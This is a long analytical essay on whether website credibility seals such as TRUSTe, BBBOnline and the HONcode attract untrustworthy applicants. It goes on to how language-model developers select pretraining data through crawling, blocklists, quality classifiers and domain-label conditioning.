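The Better Business Bureau, a US self-regulatory organisation with local branches, issued the BBBOnline privacy seal. Applicants had to belong to a branch, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Both charged large sites several thousand dollars a year, so the fee doesn't explain why their members differed. The complaints requirement is a more likely explanation, since a dishonest business would find it hard to keep a satisfactory record.

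Edelman concluded that the BBBOnline seal was of "positive, albeit limited, value", but the evidence for that is weak. At the ordinary rate, about seven of the 287 sites with the seal would be untrustworthy. Three were, which is not far enough below seven to rule out chance. None of his regressions showed a significant difference between BBBOnline's members and other sites. He wrote that the result held for complex sites, but the coefficient he printed for them is negative, so either the text or the figure must be wrong. The contrast between the two seals is better supported, since a gap between 5.4% and 1.0% would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. The gap could still partly reflect differences in the kinds of business that applied.

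The stricter check was also slow. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants and reported only 631 privacy certificates, while TRUSTe told Datamation that more than 2,400 sites had its seal (*How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*, 2006). BBBOnline later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants. Its separate reliability seal had about 50,000 members by 2009, but BBBOnline examined them less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy members. Even a reliable list of 631 sites would be of little use for selecting training data from the whole web.

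### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study on its blog. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first.

Neither figure rebuts the finding. A 12% failure rate means that about 1,050 sites applied for every 924 that passed. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, then about 17% of applicants were, and untrustworthy sites were even more likely to apply than one would infer from Edelman's numbers. If the rejected applicants were no worse than the others, the check was not singling out untrustworthy sites. TRUSTe did not publish what the changes were, so they could have ranged from rewording a privacy policy to ending a harmful practice.

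TRUSTe also answered Edelman's examples, which were four listed members whose practices he considered plainly untrustworthy. It said that Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent, and Maxmoolah, a site offering "free" gifts, had already left the scheme. It also said that it had listed FunWebProducts by mistake and never certified it, and that Webhancer was going to submit its software to a new certification scheme for downloads.

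Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight. He also found six sister sites of FunWebProducts on the member list, which made the mistake look larger, but it still could not explain the result. Even if all ten of these sites were among the 50 that failed, removing them would leave 40 untrustworthy sites out of 914, or 4.4%.

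TRUSTe had a better point when it argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The seal covered privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to spam and spyware, which visitors might reasonably have expected it to cover, but not that certified sites broke the rules they had agreed to.

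Evidence on privacy itself is mixed. Edelman cites LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. He also cites Jamal, Maier and Sunder, who found that certifications tended to deliver what they promised, but they examined only 34 well-known sites.

TRUSTe's enforcement seems to have been weak as well. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In its reply, TRUSTe pointed to its public termination of Gratis Internet, a marketing company, as proof that complaints could lead to severe sanctions. But TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in a 2004 investigation, before New York's attorney general accused Gratis of selling the personal details of 7.2 million users. Gratis denied wrongdoing.

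### The missed recertifications

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe. According to the FTC's complaint, TRUSTe promised to recertify every member each year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but did not require its members to stop describing it as a non-profit.

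The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review, and stop misrepresenting how it certified companies. It did not admit wrongdoing. TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

If that is right, TRUSTe did most of its reviews, and the FTC did not allege that the companies it missed had behaved badly. But visitors could not tell which seals it had rechecked. According to *FTC Alleges TRUSTe's Certified Privacy Seals Misled Consumers*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the order did not mention any consequences for the certified companies. A member that stopped following the rules could therefore have kept its seal for another year at no extra cost, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires.

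### Seller badges on eBay

On eBay, a badge does separate good sellers from bad. In 2009 the company replaced its Powerseller badge with a stricter one, Top Rated Seller. To earn it, a seller needed at least 100 transactions and $3,000 of sales in the previous year, very few one- or two-star ratings, and a low rate of disputes, which eBay could see but buyers could not.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) studied this change across 400 product categories. Sellers who kept a badge under the new rules provided better service than those who lost it. Some sellers who lost it improved their service and regained it within three months, and they were the only group of existing sellers whose behaviour changed significantly. New sellers were better on average after the change, though the worst of them were worse than before. The paper's explanation is that weak sellers benefited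 from the new rules because they now shared the unbadged group with better sellers.

The badge works because eBay checks what sellers have done. It reviews their records every month, so a bad seller can qualify only by cancelling fewer orders or settling more disputes. TRUSTe, by contrast, mostly required applicants to describe their practices. A certifier of health or news sites has a harder job than eBay because readers who believe a false article don't usually file a claim.

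Even with this badge, sellers mainly improve on what it measures. In 2016 eBay dropped most customer reports from the criteria because a good seller could lose the badge over a courier strike, as the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) explains. The new criteria covered cancelled orders, unresolved claims and late shipping. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that sellers then improved on those measures, and that those just below the threshold improved much more than those just above it. Some sellers were evidently doing only enough to qualify.

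Hui, Jin and Liu briefly review studies of government licensing, which have had mixed results. On a platform for home services, a licence gave customers little information they couldn't get from reviews. On the Chinese marketplace Alibaba, the average quality of food sellers rose after a 2015 law required licences.

### Lists that nobody applies to join

Adverse selection depends on people being able to choose. Akerlof quotes an insurance textbook that describes it as a risk whenever a customer "has freedom to buy or not to buy". Publishers don't choose whether a developer puts their sites on an approved list or whether NewsGuard rates them. Adverse selection is therefore a weak objection to these credentials, though it could affect the Journalism Trust Initiative, which certifies only outlets that apply.

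Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, which they can't. Being a government health agency is close to an index, since no supplement seller can become one to get on a list. Other features that might help a site get listed, such as a page of staff biographies, are easy to add. If developers favoured sites with such pages, dishonest publishers would have the same incentive to add them as to buy a seal.

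Search engines offer a comparison between places that sites buy and places that they don't. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that advertisements in search results tended to be less safe than the ordinary results beside them. The detailed figures are in his 2006 draft, which covered 1,397 popular search terms on five search engines:

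| Search engine | Untrustworthy among top 10 ordinary results | Untrustworthy among top 10 advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Yahoo | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| MSN | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| AOL | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Ask | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Sites bid for the advertising places, but the ordinary ranking depended partly on links from other sites, which untrustworthy sites found harder to get. These figures suggest the opposite of what Bill Gross, founder of the search advertising company Overture, had reportedly argued, which was that money was the best filter for search results.

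None of the sites Yahoo ranked first in its ordinary results were untrustworthy. Some people in the industry told Edelman that Yahoo's staff chose those sites by hand. If so, Yahoo was in effect using a small approved list, and it worked well for popular searches in 2006. But the test was again for spam and spyware, so the figures don't measure whether the chosen sites were accurate.

### Whether health seals had the same problem

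Sites with the HONcode seal were probably a little more accurate than others, whereas sites with the TRUSTe seal seem to have been less trustworthy than others because of adverse selection. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Health On the Net's assessors inspected each site themselves. The code's advertising rules would also have reduced the income of sites that made their money from disguised advertising.

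The two sets of studies also measured different things. A health site can publish sound advice and still send its readers too much email, so Edelman's result would not predict a health site's accuracy even if the same kind of publisher had applied for both seals.

Some good health publishers, such as Wikipedia and the French bulletin Prescrire, did without the seal, as the theory predicts. Prescrire's departure resembles Akerlof's car market, where owners of good cars withdraw because buyers can't tell which cars are good. But the well-known MEDLINEplus displayed the seal, though it hardly needed it to win readers' trust.

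## Uptake, funding and closure of health certification schemes

In 2001, more than 3,000 health sites, including MEDLINEplus, displayed the HONcode logo. The scheme more than doubled in size over the next nine years but closed in 2022. The third premise against credentials, that too few people use them to sustain the certifier, could explain the closure. Good evidence shows that readers took little notice of the HONcode. It is harder to show that their inattention caused the closure, because for most of the scheme's life sites paid nothing and public bodies met much of the cost.

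### How many sites had the seal

| Date | Certified sites | French certified sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | over 3,000 | |
| About 2008 | about 5,700 | over 300 |
| November 2008 | | 552 |
| September 2009 | | 921 |
| End of 2010 | over 7,400 | |
| 2012 | | 867 |
| April 2014 | about 7,400 | |
| 2020 | over 8,000 | |

Risk and Dzenowagis estimated that there were more than 100,000 health-related websites in 2001, but warned that no such estimate was very accurate. By that estimate, about 3% of health sites had the logo. The 8,000 sites that held certification in 2020 would be at most 8% of the 2001 total, and their real share was probably much smaller because more health sites had started since then.

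More than nine in ten health sites had no HONcode seal, nearly all of them because they had never applied. A filter therefore could not treat a missing seal as a sign of poor quality. Certified sites had a larger share of readers than this count suggests, since WebMD, Healthline and Drugs.com all had the seal.

Growth also slowed sharply. The foundation added almost 500 sites a year on average between 2001 and the end of 2010, when Boyer and colleagues counted certified sites in 102 countries, but only about 60 a year over the following decade. The 2014 figure comes from a Belgian government announcement, *Certification HON du site internet du Conseil Supérieur de la Santé* (news.belgium.be, 2014), which may have repeated an old number from the foundation, but the 2020 figure points to the same slowdown.

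### The French partnership

The HONcode had its best chance in France, where a law of August 2004 required the French National Authority for Health (HAS) to set up a procedure for certifying health websites. In late 2007 HAS gave the job to Health On the Net, which Digital Health's *Health on Net chosen for French websites* (2007) described as the new official certifying body for all French health websites.

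The scheme remained voluntary. According to HAS's leaflet for publishers, certification was free for them because HAS and the foundation shared the cost. The certificate cited the 2004 law, and HAS listed certified sites on its website. A publisher could therefore get an official endorsement by making a few changes to its pages.

The number of certified French sites roughly tripled in under two years, to 921 by mid-September 2009, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plus de 900 sites certifiés HON* (2009). These made up about an eighth of all the sites the foundation certified worldwide. According to an earlier article in the same doctors' newspaper, which summarised HAS's report on the first year, professional organisations ran 25% of the certified sites, individual health professionals 23%, hospitals and clinics 13%, patient associations 10% and specialist health publishers 5%.

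The first-year report also helps to explain why publishers applied. In the foundation's survey, 92% said that certification had made them more credible, 76% that they now managed their site more rigorously, and 70% that they presented health information better. The review found that 56% of 165 first-time applicant sites broke at least one principle, and most of those then complied.

These are publishers' opinions, collected by the body that certified them, and a gain in credibility matters only if readers notice the seal. By 2009 it was clear that certification was not bringing sites a larger audience. People looked for health information through search engines, and the seal had little effect on which result they chose.

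The French government did not rely much on the scheme either. A 2011 drug safety bill mentioned HAS certification in a passage about companies' websites. In *Amendement n° 273* (Assemblée nationale, 2011), the government proposed deleting the mention, arguing that HAS could certify only publishers based in France, that certification was voluntary, and that it did not cover a site's content.

The number of certified French sites had fallen to 867 by the time of HAS's *Rapport d'activité 2012*. The report concluded that certification was useful to publishers who wanted to follow good editorial practice, but that it had difficulty serving the public, and HAS announced that it would look for an alternative. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2013*, HAS did not renew the partnership, and from 7 July 2013 sites could no longer obtain the certificate with both organisations' logos. A patient fact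 sheet from France Assos Santé (2019), a federation of patients' associations, dates the break to 13 May. HAS may have made the decision in May and stopped issuing joint certificates in July, but neither document explains the difference.

HAS complained that the people the law was meant to help made little use of certification, not that the foundation's reviews were careless. It decided to teach the public to judge websites for themselves. In the fact sheet, it advised readers to check the author's interests, the date and the organisation behind the site, then compare several sources. The first three checks are much the same as those a HONcode assessor made, so each reader now had to do work that a trained assessor had previously done for them.

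HAS also concluded that the best way to fulfil the law's purpose was to make public health information easier to read and to find in search engines. That was sensible given how people behaved. If readers use the top search results, a health authority can reach more of them by improving its own ranking than by putting a logo on 900 other sites.

Prescrire had already given up the seal in 2010, and it names Formindep, a French group that campaigns for independent medical information, as another publisher that refused to be associated with it. Certification was still free in France at the time, so cost can't have been the reason. The failure HAS described was that readers ignored the seal, but Prescrire's complaint about low standards points to a different one. At least two demanding publishers thought readers would have learned little from the seal even if they had paid attention to it.

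### Who paid for the HONcode

The Health on the Net Foundation had funding problems from early on. At the time of Risk and Dzenowagis's review, the canton of Geneva and its health ministry provided most of the foundation's funding. When about 3,000 sites carried the foundation's seal, the ministry announced that it would not renew its support. California Healthline's *Health on the Net Foundation Loses Financial Backer* reported that the foundation was considering charging for accreditation but wanted to keep its independence.

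The foundation survived this crisis without charging French publishers, and HAS later helped pay for their certificates. In 2014, a year after HAS left, the foundation's government sponsors told it to become financially independent. The first year of certification stayed free, but sites now had to pay to renew: €50 for a non-profit site with few visitors, €160 for one with many, and €325 for a commercial site.

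Whether such fees could support the scheme depends on how many sites paid, which the foundation does not seem to have published. At the foundation's average of 80 minutes a review, checking 8,000 sites once a year would take about 10,700 hours, roughly the work of six full-time assessors. If every site paid, the foundation would collect between €400,000 a year at the lowest fee and €2.6 million at the highest. The higher sum would probably be enough, but the lower would barely cover six salaries in Geneva, leaving nothing for new applicants, complaints or computers. The foundation's actual fee income fell within this range only if nearly all sites renewed and paid.

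The Health On the Net Foundation tried to reduce the work of assessing sites. In 2011, Boyer and colleagues described software that checked a site for each of the eight HONcode principles and was 78% accurate. It could save an assessor some searching, but a person still had to check the results because roughly one in five was wrong.

The fees did not cause an obvious collapse in membership, since the foundation reported more sites in 2020 than in 2014. This is evidence against a simple version of the third premise, that sites drop a seal as soon as they have to pay for it. But €325 is very little for a company the size of WebMD, so the fact that large sites paid it is only weak evidence that they would have paid the full cost of an annual review.

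### The closure

In September 2022 the foundation's website carried a notice that the organisation would shut down permanently on 15 December. The only explanation was one sentence: "Despite all our efforts, it is no longer possible to maintain it."

The closure attracted so little attention that some of the code's supporters missed it. In March 2023 the moderator of HIFA, an online forum about health information, suggested comparing the HONcode with a newer British quality mark. *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023) reports that a member then looked up the foundation and found the closure notice. The moderator had backed the code for years and had long advised the foundation to make it more visible. He replied that only a tiny minority of health website users were likely to have heard of it, and contrasted it with the Fair Trade mark on consumer goods.

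The foundation most likely closed because it lacked money. It had lost one public backer early on, lost HAS in 2013 and had to start charging in 2014, and "no longer possible to maintain" fits an organisation that could not pay its staff. But the notice did not mention money, and the foundation could also have closed because key people left or because its software had become too old to keep running. It is plausible that French funding ended because readers ignored the seal, since HAS gave this as its reason for leaving, but there is no comparable statement from the sponsors in Geneva.

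By March 2024 the foundation's web addresses no longer worked, so visitors who clicked on a remaining seal could not check whether its certificate had ever been valid.

### Other health schemes

Several organisations started rival schemes around 2000, and they chose different ways to pay for them.

| Scheme | Run by | Who paid, as of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Ethics | 15 US health website companies | Members, at $6,000 each |
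| URAC | US non-profit accreditor | Applicants, at $2,000 to $5,000 plus inspectors' travel |
| QMIC | TNO, a Dutch research organisation | Applicants, at rates similar to other industrial certification |
| MedCERTAIN | Universities in Heidelberg and Bristol and a Finnish health agency | European Union |
| OMNI | British academic funding body | British public funds |

URAC checked applicants more thoroughly than the HONcode did. Its staff reviewed documents on every standard and visited the applicant, two committees considered the application, and the applicant had to set up its own committee to oversee quality. A visiting inspector can find things that a HONcode assessor could not see on a web page. But a patient group or a doctor with a blog was unlikely to pay $2,000 for this. Boyer and colleagues, whose foundation ran the competing HONcode, called the URAC scheme "very detailed but expensive"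 and wrote that some of the HONcode's rivals had disappeared and others had few applicants.

The founders of Hi-Ethics created it after the press criticised how commercial health sites handled privacy and advertising, and one of its stated aims was to give members a legal defence. They hired a law firm to make sure the principles would stand up to scrutiny, and every decision had to be unanimous. A company might reasonably pay for such a scheme even if no reader ever looked at the seal, so a certifier may survive with little public interest. The scheme will then serve whatever purpose its paying members have.

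Public funding avoided the problem of price but was no more secure. OMNI's staff chose good medical sites and catalogued them for students and researchers. They had catalogued about 4,000 by 2001, more than the HONcode had certified, and Risk and Dzenowagis described keeping up with new sites as a "Herculean task". Two smaller projects had stalled by then. The British Healthcare Internet Association, which had published quality standards in 1996, was inactive, and the sponsor of an American scoring tool had stopped paying for it. Approved lists also need somebody to pay for rechecking.

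Risk and Dzenowagis anticipated most of these problems. They listed readers who "don't know, don't care" among the drawbacks of certification, noted that its cost would exclude small but deserving sites, and warned that schemes that depended on grants were exposed to events outside their control and, at worst, to undue influence. They still rejected user indifference as an argument against quality standards because it only described how people behaved, but that behaviour is what matters most for a seal that works by changing which site people choose.

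National schemes had a smaller task. Boyer and colleagues mention Web Mèdica, which began certifying Spanish-language sites in 1998, and afgis, which has covered German ones since 2003. In England, the National Health Service ended its quality mark, the Information Standard, and the non-profit Patient Information Forum replaced it with the PIF TICK. The HIFA moderator wanted to compare the PIF TICK with the HONcode, so at least one scheme of this kind outlived the HONcode.

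The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to avoid seals altogether by seeking control of the .health domain, so that a .health web address would itself show that a source was trustworthy. *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued' (7)* (Zielinski, 2023), an account by a former WHO official, describes two attempts. Both times commercial interests prevailed, and ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, rejected WHO's application. A company now sells .health addresses.

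A domain would have had advantages over a logo. Nobody can copy it onto another site, readers see it before opening the page, and software can read it without looking anything up. Sites could also have paid for it through the ordinary registration fee. But WHO would still have had to decide which sites deserved an address and when to take one away, and a site would have had a much stronger reason to fight the loss of its address than the loss of a logo.

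### Whether readers act on labels

Part of the HONcode's problem could have been that its logo was small and usually at the bottom of a page, where visitors could see it only after choosing the site. The foundation offered a browser toolbar that highlighted certified sites in Google's results, but the toolbar helped only people who already cared enough to install it.

Experiments with more prominent labels suggest that better placement would not have changed much. Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a rating beside links in search results and social media feeds (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, 2022). They surveyed 3,337 people, encouraged a random subset to install the extension, and had browsing records for 968 of the people surveyed. After three weeks they detected no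 average change in how much news people read from unreliable sources. The labels also did not make people better at recognising popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

The participants who had read the most misinformation beforehand seemed to move towards better sources, though the evidence was only suggestive. Most participants already read few unreliable sites, so labels could change little about what they read. Three weeks is also a short time to change reading habits.

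*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) examined "extended validation" certificates. Companies could pay for one of these certificates, for which a certifier checked their legal identity, and browsers then showed the company's verified name next to the web address. The name reflected a real check, appeared on every visit and was hard for a website to fake, yet when Google removed it for some Chrome users, they behaved much as before. Chrome later moved the name out of the address bar for everyone, and companies lost the most visible benefit of the certificate.

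Neither experiment was about health, where readers may have more reason to be careful. But HAS reached a similar view after more than five years of experience with health sites.

### Credentials that software reads

The idea of having software read credentials for people is older than today's AI systems. Under MedCERTAIN, publishers were to describe their health sites in a standard machine-readable vocabulary, and outside raters could add judgments in the same form. A user would set preferences once, and the browser would filter out sites that did not meet them. Medical bodies in Germany and Spain and a French catalogue of health sites used the vocabulary in a follow-up project, MedCIRCLE. The plan needed publishers to add the labels, browser makers to support them and readers to choose settings, but mainstream browsers never adopted health-quality labels.

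An AI developer doesn't need any of these groups to cooperate. It can look up every domain in a certifier's database before training a model or answering a question, so the credential affects the result even if the user has never heard of it. The developer can also pay the certifier directly, as NewsGuard's customers do. This removes the weakness that HAS identified, but a certifier with a few large customers would be as vulnerable to one cancelled contract as Health On the Net was to a decision in Geneva or Paris.

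It also changes who has a reason to apply. The earlier example based on Edelman's formula assumed that half of visitors trusted the seal, which looks generous in light of the evidence above. With the other figures unchanged, an unknown site's yearly gain depends heavily on that share:

| Share of visitors the seal influences | Gain for unknown honest site | Gain for unknown dishonest site |
|---|---|---|
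| 2% | $200 | $320 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $16,000 |

At 2%, neither site would pay the $2,000 fee for a light check, and the certifier would have no customers. If an AI system favoured sealed sites in every answer, and this had the same effect on sales, the share would effectively be 100%. Both sites would then apply, and the dishonest one could afford to spend up to $16,000 a year to get the seal.

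## Selecting training data by source

Published recipes for open models mostly select pages by their wording and don't seem to use ratings or certificates, although developers could look up credentials before training. A page's source still affects whether it reaches the model, because crawlers visit some sites more than others, blocklists remove whole domains, and developers add collections they trust. Many developers have also trained classifiers on text from sources they favour, so the classifiers can favour those sources too, even though they are never given a page's web address.

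### From the crawl to the training mix

Common Crawl can't fetch every page it discovers. It gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, roughly those that a crawler can reach from other sites by following few links. Ostendorff found that this rough measure of reputation is a poor guide to the pages developers want. In a simulated crawl that could fetch only 10% of the pages, visiting the most central sites first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting sites at random, depending on the classifier that defined quality. A crawler given each site's true share of high-quality pages would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. In Common Crawl's early 2024 crawl, the proportion of a site that it fetched had almost no relation to the site's share of high-quality pages.

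Sampling worked much better. Another simulated crawler fetched three pages from each site, scored them, and then fetched everything from the sites with the best samples. When the crawler could fetch few pages overall, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per page fetched as crawling every site equally. In effect, the crawler rated sources from their own pages, without a certifier. Quality again means predicted usefulness for training, so the method could still favour a well-written site that is wrong.

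Developers remove domains they don't want. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, aimed mainly at fraud and adult content. They found that common blocklists also included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites, and that rules against particular words could easily remove medical and legal pages. A list of approved sites with similar mistakes would do more damage, because it would exclude every site its compilers overlooked.

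Removing duplicates discards far more text. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English-French models, removed 80% of its English web collection as near-copies. *Olmo 3* (2025) also removed exact copies, but it treated the number of copies as a weak sign of quality and planned to repeat the best text a few times in training.

Duplicates complicate any filter based on sources. If a news article appears on its publisher's site and on fifty others, deduplication software may keep only a copy from one of the fifty. A developer who then kept only certified sources would lose the article, because the remaining copy has an uncertified address. Looking up sources before removing duplicates would avoid this but would require many more lookups.

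Classifiers do much of the remaining selection. For OPEN-1B, a small open model, Donaghy and colleagues kept only pages with "educational" scores of at least 3 out of 5 from an existing web collection scored from 0 to 5, about a quarter of the total. Other filters are stricter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used pipeline, kept only 2.1% of the text in a sample of Common Crawl.

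Finally, developers mix in collections from sources they chose by hand. About 80% of OPEN-1B's 450 billion tokens came from the web. The rest included computer code, scientific papers and mathematics. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) gives a similar division, with 84% web text and 16% curated text. Gaperon's developers increased the share of higher-quality sources as training went on.

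Some developers use approved lists of sources for legal reasons. The pipeline in *MixtureVitae* (2025) admits text from a list of governmental and international domains because its developers considered the copyright risk low, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of public domain and openly licensed text. A list of government sites chosen for copyright reasons may look like one chosen for credibility, but compiling it doesn't require judging whether the sites are accurate.

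### Classifiers trained on favoured sources

A classifier given only a page's text can still favour particular sources because of the examples it was trained on. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reconstructs two early filters. The filter for PaLM, a Google model, was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from ordinary Common Crawl pages, with the first group serving as examples of good text. The filter for The Pile, a popular curated collection, used only OpenWebText as good examples. OpenWebText consists of pages linked to by users of an internet forum, who therefore indirectly decided what counted as quality. The DCLM classifier used answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, along with examples of instructions and responses.

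Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how such a filter works. The software converts each document into a list of numbers. A classifier learns to tell the favoured documents from ordinary ones, then scores every page in the crawl, and the developer keeps the top fraction. If the classifier is as good as it can be, the score is:

score = F ÷ (F + O)

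F is the probability of finding that text among the favoured documents, and O is the probability of finding it among the ordinary ones. A text four times as likely among the favoured documents scores 0.8. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of F to O. This ratio compares favoured sources with everything else, whereas the ratio that made a seal informative in the earlier worked example compared accurate pages with inaccurate ones. A false page can therefore score well if it reads like a page from a favoured source.

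In 2022 researchers tested how well this kind of preference matched factual reliability by applying the quality filter used for GPT-3 to articles from high school newspapers across the United States. Developers had wanted the filter to select text like that of respected publications. It was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthier, more educated and urban area. Its scores did not correspond to factuality or literary acclaim.

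Newer classifiers often learn from scores assigned by a large language model rather than from a list of favoured sources, but they show a similar preference for Wikipedia's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in that style while keeping the information the same. Three educational classifiers all gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, rewriting raised roughly 5% to 7% of the pages from a score of 2 or less to one that would admit them to the training data.

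Part of the problem was that the classifiers had learned from a language model's scores. Three people rated each of 100 documents by the same written criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. The experiment still shows that a publisher can raise a page's score without improving its content, much as a HONcode applicant could add a funding statement without changing its articles.

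Classifier scores also vary with a site's language. According to Ostendorff, the DCLM classifier gave the median English site a score of 0.0005 and the median non-English site 0.29, while a classifier from the chipmaker Nvidia scored English sites higher. Developers who keep only English text avoid this distortion, but it would affect any multilingual collection.

These tests concern style and language, so they don't repeat the 2022 comparison with factual reliability. *CrediBench* (2025) comes closer, with software that estimates the credibility of whole domains from Common Crawl data. The text of a site's pages predicted its credibility better than its links did, so wording contains some information about reliability. Asking a language model to rate domains was less dependable, with ratings off by about 15% on average and by more than 70% in the worst case. A developer could in principle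 use such estimates to choose training data, but *CrediBench* doesn't test models trained on the sites they favour.

### What source selection does to a model

RefinedWeb is the best-known challenge to the belief that models need text from hand-picked sources. Penedo and colleagues trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models in each pair differed only in their training text. They averaged each model's accuracy on six tasks, such as completing sentences and answering science questions.

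| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (curated) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| Web text, barely filtered | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| Web text, filtered | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered, duplicates removed) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The models trained on RefinedWeb, a collection of filtered web text, did better than those trained on The Pile, even though Penedo and colleagues had left out Wikipedia and arXiv, a large archive of scientific papers, because they expected to add such sources later. But when they put The Pile through their own filtering and duplicate removal, the smaller model's score rose to 55.2% and RefinedWeb's lead shrank from 2.8 points to 1.0, so most of the original gap came from cleaning rather than from the choice of sources.

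Nait Saada and colleagues found something similar in 2025. Models trained on web pages selected by a classifier could do better on test questions than models trained directly on the favoured documents, even when there were enough of those documents to train on. In their explanation, the classifier selects text unlike the ordinary crawl, so it passes over the weaker parts of the favoured collection and mainly removes junk. Stricter selection usually helped, but when the standard of quality was a collection of mathematical web pages, it eventually made results worse, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

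This suggests that a developer filtering by source credentials gains more from removing the worst sites than from keeping only the best. The evidence is indirect because the classifier scored individual pages rather than whole sites, and the test questions measured general ability.

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter training data at all. They compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample if they were trained long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appeared in the same document.

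Filtering remains useful for now, however. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, on a 240-trillion-token collection, unfiltered text would overtake text filtered by RefinedWeb's method at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. They also mainly measured how well models predicted other text, which is not the same as whether the models stated facts correctly.

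They expect false statements to be an exception to their result. A large model can learn to treat scrambled text separately because it looks different from normal text, but a false statement in an ordinary article provides no such clue. A model that read "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough would learn the wrong capital. To see how common the problem is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

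| Exam subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

About 92% of the pages that took a side on medical genetics questions supported the correct answer. If a seal appeared on 30% of the supporting pages and 15% of the refuting ones, as in the earlier worked example, keeping only sealed pages would raise this to 96%. It would also remove 70% of the supporting pages, which could matter for facts that few pages mention. Filtering might help more on disputed subjects, because sellers of supplements and opponents of vaccines have reasons to publish false claims, while few people have a reason to publish false answers to genetics exam questions.

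No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the factual accuracy of models trained with and without a source-credential filter. Evidence on whether filtering by credentials would make a model more accurate is therefore indirect, even if the evidence on the credentials themselves is good.

A controlled test of filtering by source should be feasible. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on 550 billion tokens with and without documents that a filter had picked out by subject. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Someone could run the same comparison using a list of certified or highly rated sites as the filter. A fair test would also need a third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, because losing text can affect a model whatever the text's source.

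*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measures how often models make things up, but it filters individual claims rather than sources. It also concerns fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses much less text.

### Labelling sources instead of deleting them

Developers who filter training data by source must decide in advance which sources to exclude. If they instead label each document with its site's address, they can train the model on every source, and the model predicts each token from the address as well as the preceding text.

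Suppose a medical journal reports that a supplement doesn't prevent heart attacks and a shop's website claims that it does. In ordinary training, each page pushes the model towards a different answer. If each page starts with a label giving its site's address, the model can learn that the first statement is likely after the journal's address and the second after the shop's. It can also learn that pages from one of the sites tend to agree with other informative text, but the labels don't identify which statement is true.

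*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes training models on documents with the site's domain name added, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training and on plain text for the last 10%. The models were not trained to predict the domain name. The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters and tested them on ten tasks, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

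| Training method | Tokens | Average over ten tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Classifier selects 70% of a larger pool | 160 billion | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, with more text | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| Address labels | 160 billion | 56.7 | 38.5 |

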